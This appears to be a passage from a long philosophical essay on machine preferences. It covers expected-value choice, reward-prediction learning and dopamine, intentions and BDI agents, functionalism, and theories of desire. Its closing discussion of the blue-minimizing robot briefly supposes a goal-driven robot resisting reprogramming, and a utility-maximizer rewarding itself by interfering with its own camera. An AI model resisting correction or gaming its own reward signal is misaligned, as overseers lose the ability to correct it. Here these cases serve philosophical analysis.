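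The arm would also have switched if the chance had stayed at 0.5 and the value of fresh coffee had risen to 10, giving coffee an expected value of 5. Someone who saw only the switch could not tell which number had changed. To find out, they could offer the arm coffee that is certain to be fresh and see which other drinks it gives up for it. Similarly, a friend who starts ordering coffee may have come to like it more, or may have heard that the café bought a better machine. In the arm, the probabilities play roughly the role of beliefs and the values that of desires, though philosophers disagree about whether a stored number could be a desire.

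Cavacava complained on The Philosophy Forum that a program's filters never change, whereas a person can have milk today. A satiety variable, which records how much of something the system has recently had, would meet much of this complaint. For example, each cup could lower the value of that drink by 1 for the rest of the day, and the options could now include milk, which is worth 3 and is always good. In this example, every cup comes from a new pot, so one good cup is no evidence about the next.

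| Drink of the day | Tea | Coffee | Milk | The arm takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | tea |
| Second | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | coffee |
| Third | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | tea |
| Fourth | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 | coffee |
| Fifth | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | ? |

The instructions are the same all day, but the arm's ranking of the drinks keeps changing. To predict the third drink, someone would need to know both the instructions and what the arm had already taken. Cavacava could reply that the rule for satiety is fixed, and that a person can get tired of the whole routine. A programmer could make that rule variable too, but some rule would always govern the changes.

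### Buridan's ass

At the fifth drink, coffee and milk are tied. Philosophers know this problem from the story of an ass that stands midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The ass is named after Jean Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, but nobody has found the story in his writings. Aristotle had already mentioned a man, equally hungry and thirsty, who stays where he is between food and drink.

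A program could get stuck between two equally scored options. If one instruction moves an arm to coffee when coffee scores higher, another moves it to milk when milk scores higher, and none covers a tie, the arm will not move when the scores are equal. Programmers can easily avoid this by having the arm take the first of the highest-scoring drinks on its list, or by using a random number to pick one. Which drink it takes then depends on the order of the list or on the random number.

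The tie-breaker explains why the arm took coffee rather than milk, but it does not make coffee the better choice. People are often in the same position, as when a shopper takes one of many identical tins from a shelf. She has a reason to take a tin but no reason to prefer the one she takes, and it would still be odd to conclude that she did not act for a reason. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking", as opposed to "choosing".

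The computer scientist Leslie Lamport found that physical machines cannot entirely avoid the ass's problem. Suppose a device has to turn a continuously varying input, such as a voltage, into one of two outputs. Near the boundary between inputs that produce different outputs, the device can take longer than any time limit we set to settle on one. Adding a coin toss for ties does not help, because the device must then determine whether the input is a tie. Engineers therefore allow enough time that a circuit is extremely unlikely to remain unsettled.

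### Learning from reward

Nobody has to type in the arm's numbers. Suppose it receives a reward signal of 1 when a cup of coffee turns out to be fresh and 0 when it is stale. A simple learning rule then adjusts its estimate after each cup:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward and the current estimate. If the estimate is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and a fresh cup gives a reward of 1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. A stale cup would have lowered it to 0.45. Coffee's expected value is now 4.4, so the arm still chooses tea at breakfast. A second fresh cup raises the estimate to 0.595 and coffee's expected value to 4.76, and the arm switches to coffee.

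An arm that always takes the drink with the higher expected value may never correct a mistaken estimate. One unlucky early cup of coffee can lower coffee's expected value so much that the arm always chooses tea and gets no further evidence about coffee. Designers therefore often make a learning system try other options now and then, sometimes at random.

When a program learns, we can explain its action by its stored estimate, which selects the coffee this morning, and by the cups of the past few weeks, which produced that estimate. A different history would have led to a different choice, as would a different learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, a single fresh cup would have taken the estimate to 0.75. We could also change what triggers the reward signal. An arm that received a 1 for every stale cup would learn to seek out stale coffee.

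In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version of the rule, temporal difference learning, that works from moment to moment and does not have to wait for the final outcome. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward received, V is the total future reward that the system predicts from a given situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A good sign can therefore produce a positive error before any reward arrives. The same rule can also make a system value the sign.

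### Do dopamine neurons signal prediction errors?

The formula became famous outside computer science because the firing of some brain cells seemed to match it. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared it with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they responded to the light and no longer to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come.

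The formula gives the same three results. Let the juice be worth 1 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1. Before training, the monkey predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, it predicts juice when the light appears, so the unexpected light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice is then expected and produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

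Schultz and colleagues found these responses in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons, and other laboratories have since found similar signals in other species and with other methods. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) also describes a test of whether the signals cause learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and experimenters then add a sound, the rat normally learns nothing about the sound because it already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons, rats did learn about the added cue.

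Other findings fit the simple theory less well. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine release can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the theory predicts no error there. The theory can account for this with a modest change in how value rises near the goal. It is harder to explain evidence that dopamine helps animals learn which neutral event follows another when there is no reward. Some researchers now think dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction, and others think it signals how noticeable or important an event is.

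*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against the idea that animals learn a fixed amount from each reward. The researchers played thirsty mice a short tone and then gave them sugar water. Mice that waited one minute between trials needed an average of 94 trials before they licked in anticipation at the tone, while mice that waited ten minutes needed about 9, so both groups took roughly the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the mice that waited longer. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the mice that got ten times as many rewards in an hour should have learned far more in that hour.

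One could keep the formula by letting the learning rate increase with the time between rewards, but that increase would need an explanation. Burke and colleagues prefer a model of retrospective learning, in which each reward triggers an update about which cues came before it, and longer gaps between rewards make each update larger.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues had already argued against a retrospective model of this kind in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They taught mice that water followed a certain odour 75 per cent of the time, then gave them extra water between the odours. The mice licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. But when a new odour came before the extra water, the mice licked as much as before in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to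 it fell less. In both conditions the original odour preceded the same share of the rewards, so a simple retrospective measure should not distinguish them. Temporal difference learning can distinguish them if the model also assigns a value to the waiting time between odours. Extra water that no odour predicts makes waiting more valuable, so the original odour is less of an improvement over waiting.

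*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests in reply that the mice may have treated the two odours as partly alike. If so, they could keep a general association between odours and water as long as some odour preceded every reward, and this would protect what they had learned about the first odour. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference theory significantly or to abandon it.

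All these accounts describe procedures that someone could write as a program, so the dispute does not threaten the power-and-coding claim. But it does weaken a popular argument for that claim, which is that the brain turned out to use a rule computer scientists had already written. Dopamine may also affect action without any learning. An hour after taking L-DOPA, KD moved his eyes faster towards the rewarded side, which looks more like a change in how strongly money motivated him than the slow result of correcting many predictions.

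### Plans and commitment

Suppose the arm recalculates every second and its estimate of the chance of fresh coffee wavers around 0.5625. It keeps turning back and forth between the teapot and the coffee, and pours nothing. This behaviour is absurd, even though each turn follows from the latest expected values.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes how people avoid this. On his view, an intention is more than a strong desire or a desire combined with a belief. A woman may want very much to play tennis this afternoon and still be weighing it against other things. Once she intends to play, the matter is settled unless something makes her reopen it. Her intention then shapes her further thinking. She has to work out how to get to the court, and she does not seriously consider a film that starts at the same time. People benefit from settling some things in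 advance because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other and with their own future selves.

She is on the bus at two o'clock because she decided at breakfast to play tennis, and she may not have compared tennis with anything else since. Making the film slightly more attractive would have changed her choice at breakfast, but it might not be enough now, because something would have to get her to reconsider.

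Working out whether a plan is worth rethinking takes time, and so does working out whether to work that out. This is a difficulty for the view that commitment is just expected value with the time and effort of rethinking included. Bratman thought that people mostly rely on habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, and that we should judge those habits by how well they serve people over the long run. A good habit will sometimes make a person stick to a plan she would have dropped if she had thought about it again.

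Computer scientists took up these ideas in belief-desire-intention programs. An early example was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed in the 1980s and applied to handling faults on the space shuttle. Such programs typically update their stored beliefs from new information, list the goals and plans now available, adopt one as an intention, carry out its next step, and then repeat the cycle. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack added a filter, which removes options that conflict with existing plans, and an override, which lets an important enough option through anyway.

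Such a program also needs a rule for when to give up an intention, and Anand Rao and Georgeff distinguished three. A blindly committed system keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded one also gives up when it believes that success is impossible. An open-minded one does the same, and also gives up when it no longer has the goal. If someone smashes the teapot while the arm is reaching for it, the blindly committed arm carries on and the other two stop. If the arm's satiety variable makes tea unattractive on the way, only the open-minded arm stops.

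David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simulated grid where targets appeared and disappeared to test how often an agent should reconsider its plans. Bold agents, which finished their plans before reconsidering, did better when the grid changed slowly, but cautious agents, which kept stopping to reconsider, did better when it changed quickly. The best degree of commitment therefore depends on how fast the surroundings change, and two programs with identical beliefs and goals may act differently because one reconsiders more often.

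A plan can also break a tie between options. Once the arm has chosen coffee for its fifth drink, it doesn't need to compare coffee with milk again on the way. Bratman later described policies about which desires to give weight to, and used them to explain what makes an action a person's own.

### The seven capacities

These mechanisms do not form a neat ladder. A thermostat corrects its errors and cannot plan, while a program that follows a long plan may learn nothing from it. Chai and Railton therefore treat their seven capacities as a profile, in which a system can have each one to a greater or lesser degree. The mechanisms fit into it like this:

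1. Representation, of the system's own state and options as well as its surroundings. A thermostat has a little, namely one temperature.
2. Goal-directedness. The homing torpedo has one goal.
3. Expectation, as when the arm arrives at 4.5 for tea.
4. Decision-making, by expected value or by some other criterion. A tie-breaker belongs here.
5. Planning and self-monitoring. The General Problem Solver could construct sequences of actions, and belief-desire-intention programs also keep track of their progress.
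6. Learning, as when a stale cup lowers the arm's estimate for coffee.
7. Autonomy, or doing all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton think these capacities explain behaviour because they work together. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room by moving around it, check the dust level from time to time, and switch itself on when there is enough dust. To explain its path across the floor, we have to mention its map, its readings and the task of cleaning, whereas a draught is enough to explain why a speck of dust drifts along the same path. Chai and Railton are willing to call both the vacuum cleaner and the sponge larva agents of a limited kind.

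More sophisticated agents, in their view, can also remember particular episodes, reflect on themselves, understand other minds and regulate their behaviour by norms. The arms described here can do none of these things. The seventh capacity also doesn't require a system to set its own goals. The vacuum cleaner runs all afternoon without help, but its manufacturer chose cleaning as its goal.

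## What does functionalism say a preference is?

The arm at breakfast stores an 8 for fresh coffee and a 5 for hot tea, and these numbers help select its drink. Functionalists hold that whether something is a particular mental state, such as a preference, depends on its causal role and not on what it is made of. For the arm's numbers, that role includes three things: what produces them, what they produce, and how they interact with the arm's other states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalism has roots in Aristotle's conception of the soul and Hobbes's picture of the mind as a "calculating machine", but philosophers fully developed it only in the last third of the twentieth century.

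*From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back* (Hensel, 2008) describes functionalism as a combination of two older theories. Behaviourists thought a mental state was a tendency to behave in certain ways, and identity theorists thought it was a state of the brain. The behaviourists had particular trouble with desire. A man who wants coffee will open the left-hand cupboard only if he believes the coffee is in there, so we can't define his desire as a tendency to open it. Functionalists avoid this problem by defining a desire partly by what it does in combination with other mental states, such as beliefs. They agree with the identity theorists that these states are real things inside the person.

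### Putnam's machine tables

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block illustrates the machine version of the theory with a vending machine. A Coke costs ten cents, and the machine accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Coin | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | gives nothing, goes to S2 | gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
| Dime | gives a Coke, stays in S1 | gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

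This is a machine table. It specifies the coins and the drinks directly, but it specifies S1 and S2 only by how they connect to the coins, the drinks and each other. S2 might be the position of a lever or a charge in a chip. Block suggests calling S1 "dime-desire" and S2 "nickel-desire" as a crude picture of the theory. He adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine desires anything, because the theory is about far more complicated tables.

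The classic statement of functionalism is Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1975), first published in 1967. Putnam used a probabilistic automaton, which is like a Turing machine except that its table can contain probabilities. For every combination of a state and a full set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and of each movement. A worn vending machine that drops the Coke 95 times in a hundred would need such a table. Putnam calls the whole table the system's functional organisation. He calls the state the system is in at a given moment its total state, such as S2 for the vending machine after one nickel.

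Putnam's example was pain. He proposed that an organism can feel pain if it has the right kind of functional organisation, and is in pain when its sensory inputs belong to a certain group. He admitted this was vague, but he thought the organisation would have to include something like a "preference function", which ranks outcomes, and something like an "inductive logic", which lets the organism learn from experience. Inputs that signal damage must also rank very low on the preference function. On this theory, a creature that had no preferences about what happened to it could not be in pain, however much damage its sensors detected.

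The breakfast arm has toy versions of both parts. Its values for the drinks rank the outcomes, and its learning rule adjusts its estimate of the chance that the coffee is fresh. So the requirement of "something like" a preference function is easy to meet, and Putnam left it to future psychologists to work out what else a person has.

A preference is also hard to match with a single total state. The total state of the woman at breakfast changes with every sound she hears, but she has preferred tea for years. In any one of these states, she also prefers butter to jam and wants to stay awake. It makes more sense to identify her preference for tea with a pattern in the table. Across a wide range of total states, she will probably reach for the tea if she can have either drink.

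### What Putnam said about machines that prefer things

Putnam dealt with preference more directly in *The Mental Life of Some Machines* (1975), which he first read at a symposium in 1962. He wanted to understand words such as "preferring" and "believing" by applying them to machines, and to show that materialism, dualism and behaviourism were mistaken even about the machines. He declined to discuss whether using "preference" for a machine stretches the word. Piccinini says in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* (2004) that Putnam accepted that machines have preferences in a rather different sense from people, but did not think this affected his argument.

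Putnam concluded that to know for certain what someone prefers, we have to know something about their functional organisation. A list of their chemicals would not tell us, and neither would a list of everything they do or might do. The arm's preference, for example, is not a particular arrangement of electrons, because an arm made of cogs could rank the drinks in the same way. It is not a tendency to take tea either. The arm ranks fresh coffee above hot tea, but still takes tea because it expects the coffee to be stale. Explaining this does not require a soul, though functionalism does not rule souls out, since Putnam noted that a body and a soul together could also be a probabilistic automaton.

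Putnam used hunger as one of his examples against the identity theory. We call both mammals and octopuses hungry, and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger has a different physical and chemical basis in each. If so, hunger cannot be one type of brain state. We also recognise such states by their role. For example, we would not call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to be trying to drink and stopped once it had drunk enough.

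Hensel thinks this argument underestimates the identity theory. Neuroscientists often treat brain regions in different species as the same, and use findings about cats or marmosets as evidence about people. The dopamine research fits his view to some extent, since L-DOPA restored feeding in mice and made KD respond to money. But neuroscientists identify brain regions partly by what the regions do, so these comparisons still depend partly on functional role, and none of this would help an identity theorist account for preferences in a computer program.

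### Lewis and a definition of preferring tea to coffee

Putnam offered a scientific hypothesis, but David Lewis thought we already have the theory we need, because everybody knows roughly what causes desires and what desires cause. He called this common-sense psychology a folk science, and proposed to define each mental state by the role it plays in that psychology. "Pain" then means "the state that does such-and-such", and scientists can discover which state that is in human beings.

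The method comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. We write down the theory and replace every word for a mental state with a variable, but keep the words for what goes in and what comes out. Here is a very small theory about drinks:

1. A run of fresh tea and stale coffee tends to make people prefer tea to coffee.
2. Two full pots in front of people's eyes tend to make them believe that they can have either drink.
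3. People who prefer tea to coffee, and believe that they can have either, usually reach for the teapot.

If we write P for the preference and B for the belief, we get a definition. Someone prefers tea to coffee if and only if there are two states, P and B, such that:

- a run of fresh tea and stale coffee tends to cause P;
- two full pots in front of the eyes tend to cause B;
- P and B together usually cause the hand to reach for the teapot; and
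- the person is in P.

In symbols, if T(P, B) stands for the first three conditions, then x prefers tea to coffee ↔ ∃P ∃B (T(P, B) and x is in P). The right-hand side contains no word for a mental state, so the definition is not circular. The definition needs the word "usually" because a person who prefers tea may be too tired to pour it. Similarly, some of the patients with auto-activation deficit seemed to register the value of money without squeezing any harder for it.

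Even this small definition helps distinguish the two arms that stored the same numbers but followed opposite instructions. In the arm that picks the lower number, the numbers play the role of a preference for coffee, because that arm uses them to move its hand to the coffee. Someone who read only the numbers might conclude that both arms preferred tea, but a number's meaning as a preference depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

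The definition is too broad. A robot arm with a camera and a learning rule would satisfy it. Block makes the same complaint about a short definition of pain, which fits a machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch". The natural reply is to use a much longer theory, which adds that preferences also lead people to make plans, pay more for one thing than another, feel disappointed and answer questions about what they like. Theories of desire disagree about how many of these effects a state must have to count as a desire.

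Block doubts that a functionalist theory can include the right amount of psychological detail. A theory with little detail counts simple machines as having minds, a fault he calls liberalism. A theory that describes human psychology in detail may deny minds to octopuses and Martians, which he calls chauvinism.

Liberalism may not be a serious problem for preferences. Chai and Railton think agency comes in degrees. Perhaps preferring does too, in which case the arm has preferences, but to a much smaller degree than the woman does. It is much harder to believe that a machine with a recorded "ouch" is slightly in pain.

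### Speed, organisation and computation

On both Putnam's and Lewis's versions of functionalism, organisation explains the choice, which counts against the power claim. A machine table does not specify how fast the system runs. Block imagines intelligent beings who seem almost inanimate until time-lapse films show them talking to each other, and he sees no reason to deny them minds because they are slow. Memory matters more than speed, since a system needs enough different states to realise the table, but the number of states does not determine how they connect.

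(Slowing down only some of the parts is another matter. Putnam suspected that time delays are important in the brain, and a delay between one part and another could belong to the organisation.)

Functionalism less clearly supports the power-and-coding claim. Putnam wrote in 1964 that if the human brain is a probabilistic automaton, any robot with the same machine table has the same psychology as a human being. Piccinini argues that functionalism alone does not establish that the brain is such an automaton. He mentions an engine's valve lifters, which open the valves that let in fuel. Anything that does this job is a valve lifter, whatever its shape or material, but the engine isn't computing anything. A desire might likewise have a causal role that no program captures, in which case functionalism would be true and the power-and-coding claim false. According to Piccinini, Putnam moved from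 functionalism to its computational version without giving an argument.

### Block's nation of a billion people

Block imagines that the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. He chose China because it had a billion inhabitants. Each citizen gets a two-way radio and is responsible for one square of a person's machine table. Satellites display a letter for the current state. When the letter is G and a certain input arrives, the citizen responsible for that square sends the right output and changes the letter to M, and the rest do nothing. The outputs go by radio to an artificial body, which behaves just as the person would.

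Block doubts that the nation has any mental states, especially experiences. If it has no experiences, then tasting tea cannot be a state in a machine table, because the nation would be in that state without tasting anything.

Suppose the table belongs to the woman at breakfast. The body reaches for the teapot. If the pot were empty, it would go to the kitchen for more, and if someone offered it money to drink coffee, it would switch for about the same amount as she would. It would do all this even if every citizen hated tea. If a preference is a causal role, the nation has a preference for tea, and that preference explains the body's movement much as hers explains her own. Someone who thinks a person can't prefer tea unless it tastes good to them will disagree. So the example is mainly an objection about experience, and it applies to preference only if preference requires experience.

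Block also argues that we should not infer pain from the body's winces, since the best explanation of them is that somebody designed the system to imitate us. We could make the same argument against inferring a preference from its reaching for tea, but the design explains why the nation has this machine table. We still need the table to explain why the body took tea this morning when there was coffee beside it.

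Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing can feel pain if it divides into parts that each have the right organisation for pain. This was meant to rule out swarms of bees. Block replies by imagining people smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships to imitate the particles of ordinary matter. If you lived among this matter and ate it, your body would eventually be made of it, and he thinks you would still feel pain.

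Other functionalists accept the result. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines one of them saying that he would think his best friend no less intelligent if the friend turned out to have little people in his head, because internal differences that never affect behaviour are irrelevant. This reply is risky because functionalists are supposed to care about what happens inside. A functionalist could instead say that the friend's head has the right internal organisation. Block would still ask whether the friend has experience. He admits that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like a promising place for experience either, but answers that we know from our own case that brains have it.

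### Could a rock run the same program?

In 1967 Putnam remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. In 1988 he turned a stronger version of this remark against functionalism, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings affect it.
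2. Between 12:00 and 12:07 it therefore passes through seven different conditions, one for each minute. Call them s1 to s7.
3. Take a program that alternates between two states, and so runs through ABABABA in seven steps.
4. Let A be the condition of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let B be the condition of being in s2, s4 or s6.

The rock has now gone through the states ABABABA, and by the same method we can match it to any program that takes no input. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

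This argument threatens the explanation of preferences. The arm with the satiety variable took tea, coffee, tea and coffee. If we label state A "taking tea" and state B "taking coffee", the rock's states match that sequence. With other labels, they match an arm that started with coffee. If a rock runs both programs, we can't explain why the arm took tea by saying which program the arm runs.

Chalmers replies that a system must do more than go through the right sequence once to run a program. Whenever it is in state A it must go to state B, however it got there, and its transitions from all the states that never came up must also match the program. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that has no label. The arm at breakfast would have taken coffee if the chance of fresh coffee had been above 0.5625, but nothing similar is true of the rock.

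Chalmers then found that this stricter condition was too weak. A rock meets it for every program without input if the rock contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Programs with input require more, but a system that behaves correctly, and also has a dial and a record of all its inputs, counts as running any program with that behaviour. For example, if such a system always printed zero, it would count as running a program that tests whether numbers are prime and prints zero whatever the result. By the same reasoning, an arm that looked up its drink in a huge list would count as comparing values. Functionalism would then be no better than behaviourism, since anything that behaved as if it preferred tea would prefer tea.

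He solves this by describing a system's state as a set of parts, each in its own region of the system, and requiring the parts to affect one another as the program specifies, whatever combination of values they have. Unlike the gigantic list, the arm has one part for the value of fresh coffee, another for the value of hot tea and others for the probabilities. If the value of fresh coffee rises from 8 to 10 and the other parts stay the same, the arm switches to coffee.

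Rocks fail this test. To fake a pass, a system would need each of its parts to keep a record of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. Chalmers would like to exclude even these impossible fakes but isn't sure how. He also worries that requiring separate regions may exclude some real computers, because they move their data around.

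Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition, one that includes the causal relations between a program's states, would probably deal with his wall. He thinks there is a deeper problem, which is that nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one. Chalmers grants that most objects run more than one program and that we choose which to describe, but says that whether an object runs a given program is a matter of fact. For the causal question, that seems to be enough. Raising a certain voltage sends the arm to the coffee even if nobody calls the voltage a number. (Searle also holds that a machine's purposes exist only for an observer, which is a question about ownership.)

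### Why Putnam gave up his own theory

In *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, Shagrir (2005) calls Putnam the father of the doctrine and holds him largely responsible for its demise. According to Hensel, Putnam was criticising it by 1973, six years after his main statement of it. One of his reasons was the rock argument, and another was an argument about meaning, which he set out in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*.

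Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, an Englishwoman and her double on the other planet could have had all the same things going on in their heads. Yet Putnam held that the Englishwoman meant H2O by "water" and her double meant XYZ. If both prefer water to wine, then one prefers H2O to wine and the other prefers XYZ, even though they have the same functional organisation. If Putnam is right, a person's machine table does not determine what her preferences are for.

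Block deals with this by restricting functionalism to the aspects of mental states that lie within the person. This does little to weaken the causal explanation, because the two women share an organisation that leads each to choose the jug over the bottle, and both would drink as before if someone secretly swapped the jugs. It does more to weaken the power-and-coding claim, taken literally, because two people with the same power and coding could want different things. A defender of that claim would have to add people's surroundings to their power and coding.

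Putnam's other conclusion applies to preference even without the example of the second planet. According to a review of *Representation and Reality*, he came to deny that mental states of the same kind share any nature that science could specify, though he still allowed that each particular state might depend on computational states. A woman in Leeds and a man in Osaka may both prefer tea to coffee, she because she grew up with it and he because his doctor advised it. Their machine tables may have nothing in common that the tables of people without this preference lack, although *The Nature of Mental States* had predicted that they would share such a feature.

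*A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism* (2003) finds severe problems in all three of his main arguments: the argument about the rock, the denial that such reductions are possible, and an argument from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. Reviewing Putnam's book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking thought that cognitive scientists might find it less disturbing than they would expect. Putnam had wanted a single theory of the mind's place in nature, whereas cognitive scientists mostly work piece by piece. Someone who wants to know why the woman in Leeds took tea this morning can study her organisation without first finding out what she shares with the man in Osaka.

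## When does a state count as a desire, and does a simple robot have any?

When Nora wants tea, she tends to make some. Until she gets it, she feels an urge for it, keeps thinking about it, enjoys the thought and considers having it a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses this example to introduce a disagreement. Philosophers accept that these effects usually occur together but disagree about which of them makes her state a desire. Functionalists also need an answer, because they have to say which effects belong to a desire's role. We can compare the answers by applying them to a machine that shows very few of these effects.

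### The blue-minimizing robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 LessWrong post by Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot's whole program is to move forward a certain distance, sweep the camera round, calculate the average colour of the pixels and, if the blue component passes a threshold, stop and fire the laser at the part of the scene that looks blue before moving on.

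Someone watching would probably say that the robot's goal is to get rid of blue objects. Perhaps surgeons use it to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye, or the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five metres away. On every visit, the robot fires at the hologram, which has no effect, and not at the projector, although destroying the projector would get rid of the blue.

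Next, someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does not shoot this person to prevent the change, though it would shoot them if they were wearing blue. Once the lens is on, the robot does not correct for it and starts shooting at yellow things.

Finally, Alexander gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read the robot's source code and learns about the robot only by watching what it does, so it may decide that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Even if we teach the module exactly how a hologram projector works, the robot will still fire at the hologram, because the program that controls the laser takes no input from the module. With the lens in place, the module notices that it is shooting yellow objects, and it may feel ashamed and wonder why it can no longer find the will to destroy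 blue ones.

Alexander concludes that our first mistake was calling this a blue-minimizing robot. He thinks a more careful description, such as minimizing whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms, would be like bending a curve to pass through every data point. The goal belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and was lost when somebody turned it into code. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", where utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is.

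A commenter called Richard replied that this was like saying the robot has no goal because it consists of atoms. He thought control systems explain goals without explaining them away, as physics does with rainbows. On his view the robot is a control system, like a thermostat. Its goal is to keep the number of blue objects at zero, and firing the laser reduces that number in the surroundings its designers had in mind. He took the hologram to show only that a control system can encounter conditions it is unable to control.

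Alexander answered that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. He also compared the robot with one that had the goal of killing terrorists. The robot with that goal would stop a hacker who tried to reprogram it to build cars, because more terrorists would survive if it built cars instead, whereas the blue-minimizing robot would let anyone rewrite its program.

This second test is too strict. A man trying to give up coffee may badly want a cup, yet he would be grateful to a hacker who removed the craving. The hologram is better evidence for Alexander's view. "It is trying to reduce the amount of blue" and "it fires at whatever looks blue" lead to different predictions in that room, and the robot does what the second one predicts.

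### Wei Dai's robot

Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a robot that behaves in the same way but has a model of the world and a utility function. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will turn it another colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. If each blue cell counts for −1 and three are in view, the robot predicts a total of −3 if it does nothing and −2 if it shoots one, so it shoots. Wei Dai asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the real world is not a grid of cells with colours of their own.

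One commenter guessed that the robot wants fewer blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent ranking of states of the real world. Another pointed out that if nothing in the utility function requires the grid to match reality, interfering with the camera would be as good as using the laser. A third saw no reason to care what the robot actually wants, since the robot certainly doesn't care. On this commenter's account, people care about what they really want because they have extra structure that lets them say "I don't really know" and defer to a smarter version of themselves. Someone else then imagined a robot that gives this answer when asked and goes straight back to shooting blue things, so the extra structure would have to do more than produce the right words.

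The same difficulty comes up with ordinary desires. If Nora wants tea, she might want to own a cup or to drink one, now or someday, but there is normally a fact about which would satisfy her. For the robot, the possible desires include a world without blue objects, a grid without blue cells, and a laser that fires whenever the camera registers blue. Before choosing among them, we need to know whether the robot wants anything.

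### Wanting as a tendency to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theories define desire by action. In the simplest of these, to desire a state of affairs, such as drinking some tea soon, is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The definition requires only a disposition because people don't always act on their desires. For example, Janet may crave a mango when she has run out but not feel like going to the shop.

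Under this definition, the blue-minimizing robot desires to fire at whatever looks blue, because it is disposed to do so. But the definition also implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, since she tends to act in a way that brings stuttering about.

A more careful version adds beliefs, so that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p. Michael Smith is its best-known defender, in works including *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). The woman with a stutter does not do whatever she believes will make her stutter, so on this view she does not desire to stutter. Alexander's robot has no desire of this kind either, because no belief about what the laser achieves plays any part in firing it.

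Wei Dai's robot does better, because its prediction works together with its utility function much as a belief about means works together with a desire. If we changed it to predict that blue cells stay blue when shot, it would stop firing. If we added the prediction that shooting the grey projector removes the blue cells in front of it, it would shoot the projector. It is doubtful that we should call this prediction a belief, though, because the robot keeps predicting that its shots will work however often they fail.

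Dennis Stampe found a problem with the careful version as well. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the belief makes her so nervous that she serves that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will lead to a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan's and David Papineau's theories avoid this result because they define a desire as a state whose function is to produce actions. Causing double faults is not the function of the player's belief, even when the belief does cause them.

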